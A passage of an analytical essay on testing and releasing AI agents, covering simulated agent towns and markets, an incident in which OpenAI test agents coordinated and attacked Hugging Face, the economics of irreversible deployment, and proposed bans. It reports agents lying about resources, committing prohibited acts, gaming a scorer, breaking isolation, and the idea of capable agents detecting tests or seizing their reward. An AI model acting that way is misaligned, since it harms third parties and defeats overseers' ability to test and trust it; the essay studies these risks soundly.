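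Bots trained to imitate people adapted more slowly than real people, and mixed groups did worse in one cooperative game than groups of only people or only bots. Separate tests of the people and the bots would have suggested the opposite result for mixed groups.

Telling people which participants are bots can also remove the bots' benefit. A few undercover bots that always cooperated sometimes made people more cooperative, but groups with identifiable bots did no better than groups without any. A trial with undisclosed bots may therefore not predict how labelled bots will affect people, though the benefit doesn't justify hiding bots from them.

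*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) presents the most optimistic view of mixed populations. It compares them to cities and bureaucracies, which can achieve things that none of their members fully understands. It concludes that people should put as much effort into building institutions for agents, with defined roles and checks on power, as into building the agents themselves. All three authors work with Google, and their case rests mainly on history and on how single models reason rather than on observations of agent populations. Still, their argument and that of Hammond and colleagues both imply that if outcomes depend on the rules under which agents interact, the rules need to be tested as well as the agents.

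### Simulated towns and markets

The most detailed recent experiment is by Emergence AI, a start-up that sells AI agents to businesses. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built five simulated towns and put ten agents in each for 15 days. Every town had the same jobs, rules and starting resources, but the language models differed. The agents could talk, vote, trade and write public posts, and they had to earn energy to stay active. They also had tools for punching, stealing and arson, although the rules prohibited all three.

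The table combines figures from the paper with crime counts from *Emergence World*, a shorter account on Emergence AI's website. "Crimes" are successful uses of the three prohibited tools. "Confirmed deceptions" are mostly cases where an agent claimed to have no credits when the town's records showed it had some.

| Town | Agents left after 15 days | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
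| Ten agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Ten agents on Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Ten agents on Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | 4 |
| Ten agents on GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | 0 |
| A mixture of all four models | 3 | 237 or 352 | 12 |

A single safety score would hide much of how the towns differed. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions. The GPT-5-mini town had almost no crime, but its agents failed to do what they needed to survive.

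The mixed town matters most here because it shows how the same models behave alongside agents running on other models. Emergence AI emphasises that Claude agents committed no crimes in a town of their own but did commit some in the mixed town. However, the paper reports only three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by one of the two Claude agents. That is too few to show that the other agents led them to commit crimes.

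Grok agents changed more, and in the other direction. Prohibited actions made up 4.6% of what they did in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one, or 10 of 2,277 actions. At the rate in their own town, there would have been about 105. This supports the general claim that behaviour depends on the surrounding population, but here the mixture seems to have made the agents safer.

Even this comparison is weak. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each setup "several times", but they report only one run per town. They say the overall pattern was the same each time, though the exact figures varied. The paper counts 237 crimes in the mixed town, while the website gives 352. The paper also suggests that crime there may have levelled off because the agents began to restrain one another, but the website mentions the simpler explanation that seven of the ten agents had died.

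The models were cheap, fast versions rather than the companies' best, and the agents had a tool for arson, which few real workplaces give their software. Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that agents need stronger safety architecture. It denies that the study ranks models, but the headline of a Fortune article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026), called Claude "the safest" and highlighted Grok's 180 crimes. The data don't support a ranking, but they do show that agents with the same rules can produce very different societies, and that a society can look good on one measure and bad on another.

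Simulated markets are closer to products that companies want to release. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft let customers' agents search for and buy from businesses' agents. When search worked perfectly, the best models came close to the ideal result for the market, but results became much worse as the market grew. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, so a fast reply gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. This bias looks minor in a test of one customer's agent, but in a market it would encourage businesses to reply faster instead of improving what they sell.

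Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in 2026, is for now better evidence about mixed populations with hidden human control than about what agents do by themselves. It seems to offer a large population in the open, which simulations lack, and Evans and colleagues call it an early glimpse of a future with billions of interacting agents. But people create these agents, write their instructions and can tell them what to post. The security company Wiz found the site's database exposed and counted about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents. It also found nothing to stop a person from posting as an agent. Researchers therefore can't yet tell whether a strange discussion on Moltbook came from interaction among agents or was one owner's joke.

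### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

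On the evening of 8 July, one agent set up a message board on an internal service the agents shared. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended.

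The agents divided the work, and one acted as coordinator, sending out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues examined at random, 9 had received work from the coordinator, either directly or through others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. The investigators concluded that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. Wijk and colleagues also describe one agent that declined to join because it judged the activity malicious.

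The investigators could partly explain why this happened. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for a way to pass anyway. Within hours they had found answers that the automatic scorer would have accepted. They did not rely on these answers because, judging by their messages, they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. This assumption spread through the group, and the attack grew out of efforts to get around the check, which, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented.

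The two reports differ on the purpose of the attack. Wijk and colleagues write that it "seemed" to be mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI says the agents were looking for material that would help them solve their tasks, including solutions. Each account may be true of some of the agents.

The deeper cause is still unknown. Agents had already found ways to leave one another messages during training in May, and the internal research model behind most of the attack was trained in that period. Training may therefore have rewarded this behaviour, but neither report establishes that it did. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants full inquiries into whether particular training runs reinforced such misbehaviour, and expects them to take weeks or months.

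OpenAI set the independent report's scope and could remove non-public information from it, though the investigators say they note any removal that was important to their conclusions. They spent six days at the company and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". They did not check OpenAI's separate report. But the main facts don't depend on subtle interpretation, because the investigators had the messages themselves and about 1,300 records of individual agents at work.

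This was also an unusual population. The tasks rewarded breaking into software, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, which OpenAI says would have flagged the activity. So the incident is little evidence of how often a group of shopping assistants would do anything similar.

It is much stronger evidence about testing. In May one agent left a note that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" If that agent had been alone, the note would have been a stray file that nobody answered. People can also miss the significance of such signs. In late June OpenAI's staff traced an alert to agents using a message board and decided there was no need to stop the test.

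### What a test of a population would need

Approving agents one by one does not show that they are safe as a group. The petrol stations are the most direct evidence, because the same kind of software had no measurable effect on margins when one of two stations used it and a large effect when both did. Release criteria must therefore cover how many agents will operate, which other agents and people they will meet, and what happens to the whole group.

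Akkil and colleagues propose testing models in representative mixtures of the populations they will join. For a shopping agent that a company wants to offer to every household in a country, such a test could work as follows:

1. Run the market with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 copies of the agent, and check whether prices and shortages change as the number grows.
2. Repeat this with different mixtures, such as copies of one model, several competitors' agents and simple pricing bots.
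3. Include people, some of whom shop without an agent, and record what they pay.
4. Plant a false message or a faulty agent, and count how many others act on it.
5. Compare every result with the same market without agents.

One run of each setup isn't enough. If a market collapses in one run out of 20, five runs would miss the problem 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and it would take 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse. The Emergence study says only that it used "several" runs. If that meant five, it could easily have missed a fairly common disaster.

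Passing such a test would not prove that a release is safe. Simulated customers may not adapt as real ones do, and even 10,000 copies may be too few to produce some effects. The result also applies only to the populations tested, so someone would have to repeat the test if most of the company's competitors started using the same model.

Testing can also be dangerous. A developer can often contain one agent by limiting its tools and access, but with a thousand agents the developer also has to look for every service through which they might reach one another. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, but they attacked another company before anyone had decided to release them.

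## Which effects cannot be undone, and when is it better to wait?

Even a good test of an agent population leaves some doubt about what will happen once the agents are released. The choice between releasing them anyway and waiting for more evidence depends mainly on whether switching them off would end any harm they cause, and on whether anybody would learn more by waiting.

### Degrees of irreversibility

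An effect is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would be unrealistically expensive or slow. The definition has to be loose because everything is irreversible in a literal sense. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of someone who plays tennis instead of working and can never get that afternoon back. The paper treats irreversibility as a matter of degree, so it is useful to ask how much reversing a change would cost.

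The time needed to undo a change matters as well as the cost, since a change that takes thirty years to undo is permanent for many of the people it affects. How fully the harm can be repaired also matters. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable if people can do something about it but not enough. If a refund agent pays €50 to the wrong customer, the shop can recover the money or write it off, and the error has no lasting effect. But if the agent sends a customer's home address to a stranger, the stranger will still know the address after the shop has apologised and paid compensation.

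An effect can be irreversible without being serious. Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which is irreversible but doesn't call for special precautions. In his view, irreversibility makes a serious harm worse but doesn't make a trivial one serious. He also describes losses that are unique in kind, such as the extinction of a species, for which money is no real substitute.

These tests can give different results for a single action and for a whole release. Anthropic found that 0.8% of the actions in its data appeared irreversible, and these were single steps, such as sending an email to a customer. If an office lets an agent draft all its letters, the staff can still rewrite any one of them, so no single step is irreversible. After ten years, though, the office may have nobody who knows how to write them.

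### Published model weights

The clearest case is a company publishing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that people need to run the model. People then run their own copies, which the company can't withdraw. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls sharing weights irreversible and adds that developers cannot guarantee that users will adopt later corrections. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

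Publishing a model's weights can be partly undone, because websites can delete their copies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. But 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose safeguards had been deliberately removed, and other people had repackaged each of them 2.4 times on average, producing more than 8,000 further versions. A website that deletes an original therefore still has to find the repackaged versions, and other websites may have copies too.

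These counts don't measure harm. 10a Labs also identified 1,643 applications on GitHub that used such models, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The rest may include research tools and hobby projects, and a malicious program does no damage if nobody runs it. Publishing weights also helps outside researchers, who can then study models that they could otherwise only query.

The effect of a release also depends on what would have happened without it. The leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If a competitor would publish a similar model eight months later, a company that withholds its own model delays public access by eight months. This can be enough time to repair vulnerable software, but it is a much smaller difference than "irreversible" suggests. Publishing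 a model far ahead of all other open models makes a bigger difference, because nobody else was about to publish a similar one.

### Skills that people stop practising

Loss of skill is harder to detect, because it shows only when people work without the software. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out suspicious growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after.

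The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports how often 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, when working without AI assistance. They did so in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. If the difference is real, the doctors missed adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 than before.

Something other than a loss of skill may explain the difference. The researchers did not assign procedures at random, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, and each period lasted only three months, so seasonal effects are possible. The size of the drop is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Another review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence inconsistent because a prospective trial found that doctors' skills neither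 improved nor declined.

Even if the Polish result holds up, we can learn little from it about whether the loss is reversible. Experienced doctors might recover their skill with a refresher course or a few weeks without the software, but doctors who never acquired the skill would have to learn it for the first time. Suppose 4% of a country's original specialists retire each year and all their replacements train with AI from the first day. After ten years, 40% of specialists have never worked without AI. After 25 years, nobody is left to teach the old method from experience, and the profession has to relearn it.

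A lost skill also matters less if people never need it again. Randomised trials generally found that doctors detect more adenomas while using the software, so patients may be better off overall as long as it works and stays available. The reason to preserve the skill is that the software could fail, be withdrawn or receive a harmful update.

### Institutions that come to depend on agents

People also need skill to notice that an agent is doing harm. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. Someone who approves an agent's steps all day stops paying close attention to them. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose the knowledge needed to judge it or take it over. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation" in 1983, because the more a system can do, the less prepared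 its operator is for its failures.

Mitchell and colleagues add that developers commonly use people's reactions to train their models, so if tired overseers approve poor work, later models may learn from those approvals. An organisation in this position could lose the ability to reverse a release without anyone deciding to give it up.

This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from studies of chatbots. Anthropic's figures on its programming agent give some reason to doubt its conclusion, since experienced users interrupted the agent more often than beginners did. But an interruption shows only that someone was watching, and it may come too late or for the wrong reason. Mitchell and colleagues also propose remedies, including rotating overseers, preserving their professional skills and building deliberate pauses into the software. If these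 work, the erosion is avoidable, but the agents would lose some of the speed that made them attractive.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and markets serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and buy things. If AI takes over these roles, even without any single agent misbehaving, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and people lose the means to change course.

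This is an example of lock-in, a dependence that makes a technology hard to withdraw even after people know its harms. Voting to withdraw a system helps only if something can replace it. This weakens one reply to Kulveit and colleagues, which is that citizens would keep their votes and property and could instruct their own AI systems to defend their interests. Suppose a city dismisses the 300 people who handle housing benefit and gives the work to agents. If the council finds five years later that the agents wrongly reject many applicants, it can vote that evening to stop using them, but it then has to recruit and train 300 people while applicants wait for help with their rent.

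The argument about whole societies is speculative, because no country has gone through such a change. The housing office is a more useful case for a decision-maker, who can ask how many people still know the work, how long hiring more would take, and who would do the work in the meantime.

### Deaths and catastrophes

Death is the worst outcome on every test, since no amount of time or money can reverse it. But a risk of death does not by itself settle whether to permit a technology. Every country allows cars, although they kill people every year, because their benefits are large and the number of deaths is roughly predictable. A serious agent failure in a hospital or power grid, however, could kill many people at once.

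People may not get the chance to learn from a catastrophe as they do from smaller accidents. After a plane crash, investigators find the cause and airlines change their procedures. If one failure could kill millions of people, trial and error is no longer acceptable, and there are no past cases from which to calculate the odds. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) therefore proposes separate precautionary principles for irreversible and for catastrophic harm. Some philosophers go further and reject any gamble that risks ruin.

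### When withdrawal does harm

Switching an agent off may not restore the earlier state, and it can also cause harm. In 2023 the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, changed the underlying model and added safeguards against erotic role play. The update reportedly left many users devastated, and one compared it to a partner being "lobotomized" (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025, *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*).

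The safeguards may still have been right. The case shows that correcting a product after people have come to rely on it can hurt them in a way that correcting it before release would not have. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that developers owe a duty of care to users who may invest emotionally or financially in an agent. They want developers to say clearly how long a service will last and to let users take their data elsewhere.

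Withdrawing an agent can cause practical as well as emotional harm. If a blind person does all their banking through an agent, and the bank has since closed its branch, withdrawing the agent leaves them worse off than before it arrived. Anyone who claims that a release is reversible should therefore account for the harm withdrawal would do to people who have come to depend on it.

### What waiting is worth

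In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, described a benefit of delaying an irreversible decision that ordinary calculations missed. This benefit, called quasi-option value, is the value of the information gained by waiting. For example, a government that leaves a forest standing for a few years may learn how valuable it is and can still fell it afterwards, whereas felling it now cannot be undone.

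The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a handbook on environmental decisions, lists three conditions that must hold for waiting to be worthwhile: uncertainty, irreversibility, and the chance to learn by waiting. If waiting will not reduce the uncertainty, there is nothing to gain from it.

Suppose a company wants to release a bargaining agent nationwide, and there are two periods of equal length. A full release earns society €10 million per period if the agent is harmless. There is a 10% chance that the agent is harmful, in which case a full release still earns €10 million in period one but costs society €150 million in period two. Money counts equally in both periods. The table gives the average result of each choice in millions of euros.

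| Choice | Period one | Period two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, and withdraw the agent if it proves harmful | 10 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 19 |
| Release now, with no way to withdraw it | 10 | 9 − 0.1 × 150 = −6 | 4 |
| Wait while research settles the question | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0 | 0, since releasing then would lose 6 on average | 0 |
| Run a pilot at one tenth of the scale, with harm in proportion | 1 | 9 − 0.1 × 15 = 7.5 | 8.5 |
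| Run the same pilot, when even a small release can cause the whole loss | 1 | 9 − 0.1 × 150 = −6 | −5 |

The first two rows differ only in whether the company can withdraw the agent, and being able to do so is worth €15 million. Releasing now is the best choice in the table if the company can withdraw the agent, but waiting for research is better than releasing now if it can't. Waiting gives up €10 million in period one and avoids an average loss of €15 million, a net gain of €5 million.

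That advantage depends on the chance of harm. At 5%, waiting would still give up 10 but would avoid an average loss of only 7.5. The two choices are equal when the chance is one in fifteen, or about 6.7%. This makes the decision hard for a regulator, because few people could say with any confidence whether the risk of a new agent is 5% or 10%.

The value of waiting also depends on how reliably the research finds harm. The third row assumes that it always does. Suppose instead that it finds a harmful agent only half the time and never raises a false alarm, and that the company releases any agent that passes. Half of the average loss of 15 then remains, so waiting is worth 9 − 7.5 = 1.5, less than the 4 from releasing at once. Waiting is better only if the research would catch a harmful agent more than two times in three. A ministry that announces a delay without paying for any research is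 in the fourth row, where it gives up the benefits and learns nothing.

The fourth row shows how a short horizon makes irreversible decisions look better than they are. An irreversible release now is worth 4 and waiting is worth 0 because the example ends after period two. The company collects 10 before any harm can occur and then loses only 6 on average. If a harmful agent cost another 150 in a third period, the release would lose a further 6 on average and be worth −2.

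The pilot is slightly worse than perfect research, since it may cause a small part of the harm, but it is far better than waiting and learning nothing. If even a small release can do all the damage, as it might if the pilot involved published weights, the company takes the whole risk for a tenth of the income. In this example, the pilot beats an irreversible full release only if it can cause less than 40% of the whole loss. These comparisons assume that the pilot reveals the answer, but a small one may not, since some effects appear only at full scale.

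Most real releases are between the first two rows, because the company could withdraw the agent at some cost. If withdrawal costs €50 million in disruption and compensation, releasing now is worth 19 − 0.1 × 50 = €14 million. Releasing now is better than waiting for research as long as withdrawal costs less than €100 million. Some harm would also occur before anyone noticed it, which has the same effect as a higher withdrawal cost.

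Economists define quasi-option value in more than one way, and the definitions give different numbers here. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, compare waiting with learning to waiting without it, which gives 9 − 0 = 9. The OECD chapter compares waiting with learning to the better of the commitments available today, which gives 9 − 4 = 5. A regulator who is still deciding whether to wait needs the second figure, because the first measures what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait (Traeger 2014, *On option values in environmental and resource economics*).

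Fisher and Hanemann stress that the information gained by waiting can have positive value even when waiting is the wrong choice. If the agent earned 20 per period instead of 10, an irreversible release would be worth 20 + 18 − 15 = 23, while waiting for research would be worth 18. The research would still produce useful information, but that information would be worth less than the income lost by waiting.

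### Two economic models that disagree

Economists have applied similar reasoning to AI and reached opposite conclusions. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some industries will be unable to switch back. They suggest language models in secondary schools as a possible example, because schools may be unable to remove them even if it becomes clear that they harm learning.

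Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen. Each year without one makes it somewhat less likely that one ever will, and as the danger appears to fall, industries adopt the technology, starting with those where it could do the least damage.

An industry should switch to a new technology when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming at all. If it is, it has a 5% chance of arriving in any year, and an industry that uses the technology then has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. At the start, the chance of getting stuck is therefore 0.5% per year. If the industry gets stuck, the damage continues forever and equals between one and five times what the industry produces with the new technology.

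If the damage is three times an industry's output, and the new technology grows 2.6% a year compared with 2% for the old one, being stuck with the new one costs about 193 times the industry's annual output in today's terms. With a 0.5% chance of that, one year's use carries an expected loss of almost a whole year's output. The two technologies are equally productive at first, so there is no gain to offset the loss.

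After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming falls from 20% to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years. Their formula implies that even the safest industries should wait roughly 18 years before adopting the technology.

In the model, a technology that grows faster should spread more slowly. If it grows 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, so the expected loss from one year's use in the same industry rises from 0.96 times the industry's annual output to more than five times. A short delay also sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits are far in the future. Industries where the damage is smaller than the technology's benefits should instead adopt a faster-growing technology sooner.

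These periods are much less certain than the reasoning behind them. The calculation assumes that an industry that gets stuck stays stuck forever and never finds a way to limit the damage. It discounts future money by 4% a year, barely more than the 3.8% by which the damage grows, so the distant future has enormous weight. Acemoglu and Lensman call their example simple and say the right numbers are hugely uncertain. The example supports gradual adoption, but it is not a forecast that AI needs a 40-year timetable.

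The other main result depends less on the exact figures. Companies bear only part of the damage they cause, so without regulation they adopt the technology too quickly. Industries may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company could profit from AI that spreads disinformation, and would then be among the first to use it, although the damage to democracy might be among the worst. A temporary ban in the industries with the greatest potential for harm can correct the order, which a uniform tax across all industries cannot do.

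Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that society learns about the danger as time passes, however few people use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with "learning by doing", in which people discover harm only through use, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

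Suppose the bargaining agent, if harmful, now costs 150 in each period. Only use can reveal the harm, and a full release always reveals it by the end of period one. Releasing the agent loses 6 on average in period one. If the company can then withdraw a harmful agent, period two is worth 9 on average, for a total of 3. Waiting is worth 0, because nobody learns whether the agent is harmful. A company that can withdraw the agent should therefore release it, even though it expects a loss in period one.

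If the company cannot withdraw the agent, the same release is worth −12, and a smaller first release would also lose money. But if the chance of harm were 7%, a first release at 40% of full scale would be worth about 0.8, even without the option to withdraw. The information from a small first release justifies its risk when the odds are only slightly unfavourable.

The table restates Gans's comparison of how the prospect of the two kinds of learning changes the best speed of adoption for an imaginary regulator who cares about society as a whole. The regulator is an optimist if they would permit the technology even with nothing to learn, and a pessimist otherwise.

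| How people learn about harm | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down, and pessimists may have reason to start |
| By research, without using it | No change | Optimists should slow down, and pessimists should change nothing |

The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both recommend caution to an optimist who cannot reverse the decision. Acemoglu and Lensman also concede that early adoption in a few industries might help people learn, but they leave that question for later work.

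### Which kind of learning applies to agents?

Environmental economists had the same argument decades earlier. Fisher and Hanemann distinguished "dependent" learning, which requires taking the irreversible step, from "independent" learning, which does not. An oil company learns whether there is oil under the sea by drilling exploratory wells, which is already a form of development. Biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann thought the forest was the more typical case in environmental policy, but they treated which kind of learning applies as a question of fact to settle each time.

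Some effects of agents can be measured before deployment, while others appear only once the agents are in use. A developer can find out in a laboratory how often an agent pays the wrong refund or obeys a hidden instruction. But in German towns with two petrol stations, margins rose only after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. Gans argues that laboratories can potentially identify only the direct effects of AI, and may miss those that arise when people change their behaviour in response. Simulated markets can reveal some of the effects that other laboratory tests miss.

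Fisher and Hanemann also ask how much a system must be used before people learn anything from it. If two hundred households are enough to show that a shopping agent drives up prices, the argument for learning by doing supports a trial no larger than that. It supports a national release only for effects that cannot be detected at any smaller scale.

Both models assume that people notice harm when it occurs. That is doubtful, because many agents don't identify themselves as AI and companies' own comparisons normally leave out non-users. If nobody is measuring the harm from wide adoption, people don't learn from it, and Gans's argument for speed fails. Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for growing confidence fails too, because years without reports of harm are reassuring only if harm would have been reported, and a gradual loss of skill among doctors could go unreported for a decade.

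### What delay costs

A regulator's delay also harms the people who would have benefited, and some of that harm is irreversible. Suppose a program that checks prescriptions would save 40 lives a year, but there is a 10% chance that it has a fault and would instead cause 100 deaths before anyone noticed. A year of testing would find the fault. Releasing the program immediately would save 36 lives on average in that year and cause 10 deaths, so testing first would lead to 26 more deaths on average. If the chance of a fault were 30%, immediate release would save 28 lives on average and cause 30 deaths, so testing first would be slightly better.

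Sunstein points out that climate policy involves irreversible losses whether or not governments act. Cutting emissions requires investments that nobody can recover, and not cutting them leaves gases in the atmosphere for centuries. A rule that only tells officials to avoid irreversible harm gives them no guidance when every option causes some. They have to compare how large and how likely the losses are.

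Such comparisons tend to favour whichever side is easier to see. A family whose relative died because of an agent's mistake knows whom to blame, but the people a delayed agent would have saved usually never find out that it could have helped them. A regulator can therefore expect far more criticism for a harmful release than for a harmful delay. Companies have the opposite bias, since they keep much of the profit from an early release and pay for only part of the damage.

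Keeping an alternative available can also limit the harm from a mistake. Gans recommends developing several kinds of AI in parallel, even if one dominates the market, so that people can switch if the dominant kind proves harmful. For the same reason, a hospital might have its doctors perform some procedures without AI, and a city might keep a small team of housing officers. In the example of the bargaining agent, suppose that withdrawal would cost €120 million because nothing else could do its work by then. Releasing it now would be worth €7 million (19 − 12), less than the €9 million from waiting for research. If the company spends €2 million on maintaining the old system, and this reduces the cost of withdrawal to €40 million, releasing the agent now is worth €13 million (19 − 4 − 2). A regulator could then allow the release on the condition that the company pays to maintain the old system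 until the agent's harms are known.

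## Which developments should be prevented outright?

Some researchers and campaigners argue that certain AI systems are too dangerous for any weighing of costs and benefits, and that nobody should build or release them whatever safeguards the developer offers. They disagree about which feature of a system justifies a ban, so their proposals would ban different things. Three invented cases help to compare them:

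- An office assistant reads invoices, writes to suppliers and prepares payments, but a member of staff has to approve each payment.
- An open marketplace lets anyone add an agent that sells services to people and to other agents. Each agent pays for its own computing out of its earnings and runs until the money is gone, even if the person who started it has forgotten about it.
- A copying agent can rent or take over computers and start new copies of itself on them.

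### Systems that nobody can safely test

Long-term planning agents are AI systems that plan over long periods. The worrying ones would do this far better than people can. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should forbid developers from building sufficiently capable ones, and should also control the resources needed to build them.

Their argument starts with reinforcement learning, in which software learns to choose actions that earn it a numerical reward. If staff withhold the reward for poor work, an agent can earn more by working better, but also by deceiving the staff or taking over the computer that records the reward. A poor planner would fail at either, but a very capable one might find them more reliable than good work. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to long-term planning agents in general, because people who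 can interrupt a plan are an obstacle to completing it, whatever its goal.

Developers would normally test for such behaviour. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Cohen was a fellow, explains that testers can learn whether a system would escape human control only by giving it a chance to escape. A real chance makes the test dangerous, but a capable agent may notice a fake one and behave well.

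Suppose one in ten agents of some type would deceive its owner, and a test catches 90% of the deceptive ones and never flags an honest one. An agent that passes then has about a 1% chance of being deceptive. But if deceptive agents usually recognise the test, so that it catches only 5% of them, an agent that passes still has a 9.5% chance of being deceptive, and the developer has learned almost nothing from the result.

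The Hugging Face incident supports part of this argument, because the agents reasoned about how the scorer would check them and a test led to a real attack. But the incident also showed what those agents were willing to do. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with more capable systems, and nobody knows how capable a system must be before tests stop working.

However, a ban needs a definite threshold. Osogami (2025) points out in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* that the only specific measure Cohen and colleagues suggest is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Regulators can at least estimate this. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights in the model by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in its training data, then by six. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and 15 trillion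 tokens, this gives about 4 × 10²⁵ calculations.

But much of an agent's planning ability now comes from computation it does after training, while working on a task. A model trained under the limit could plan far better if someone ran it on more machines. It is therefore easier to check that a model is under the limit than to tell whether it is dangerous, and lowering the limit as a precaution would also ban useful models that plan badly.

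This criterion also does not account for the safeguards around a product. If the office assistant ran on a sufficiently capable planning model, the ban would cover that model even though staff approve every payment.

### Systems that leave people no control

Mitchell and colleagues would ban fully autonomous agents, the top level of their five-level scale, where a system writes and runs its own code beyond the limits its developers set. They examined how autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, safety and truthfulness, and concluded that many risks grow with each level. At the four lower levels, developers decide which code the agent can use, so they can block it from contacting third parties, for example. An agent that writes new code may find a way around such a block that its developers didn't foresee.

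The main historical example in the case for prevention is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The incident is a good reason to have a person decide before any irreversible action. It is a weaker reason to ban agents that write code, because acting on a false alarm is dangerous whatever kind of program raised it.

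Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, but they also say that agents become more helpful as they need less guidance, and that accurate ones can save more time. They report the view that highly autonomous AI could help with problems such as climate change and hunger, and reply that people should keep some control even over such a system. This reply is adequate if a controlled system would provide most of the same benefits, which is plausible for many tasks but untested for the ambitious ones.

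The boundary is also unclear. In the scale's table, writing and running new code is enough to put a system at the top level, which includes programming agents such as Claude Code. The accompanying text also requires the code to go "beyond predefined constraints", and on that reading, a programming agent confined to one folder is allowed.

A developer could also avoid the ban by giving the copying agent a ready-made "copy yourself" function. The agent would then write no new code, so it would rank one level below the programming agent despite being much harder to control. A ban aimed at loss of control would work better if it depended on whether people can override and stop the system. Mitchell and colleagues also call for reliable override systems, but they don't use these to define the banned level.

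### Too many steps without a person

Osogami would limit the number of actions an agent may take in a row without a person's involvement. He is concerned about human extinction and other irreversible global catastrophes, but a sequence of normal actions can also cause smaller harms. The office assistant may look up a supplier, update its bank details and prepare a payment. If the new bank details come from a forged e-mail, the clerk sees a familiar supplier's name, approves the payment and sends the money to a thief.

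Under his proposal, developers first exclude actions that are dangerous by themselves, such as launching a nuclear weapon. They then raise the limit on how many actions the agent may take, one action at a time. Once there is enough evidence that all sequences of, say, 19 actions carry very low risk, the agent may take 20. The developer would give the regulator a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and the evidence from shorter sequences. When the agent reaches the limit, it has to consult a person or shut down.

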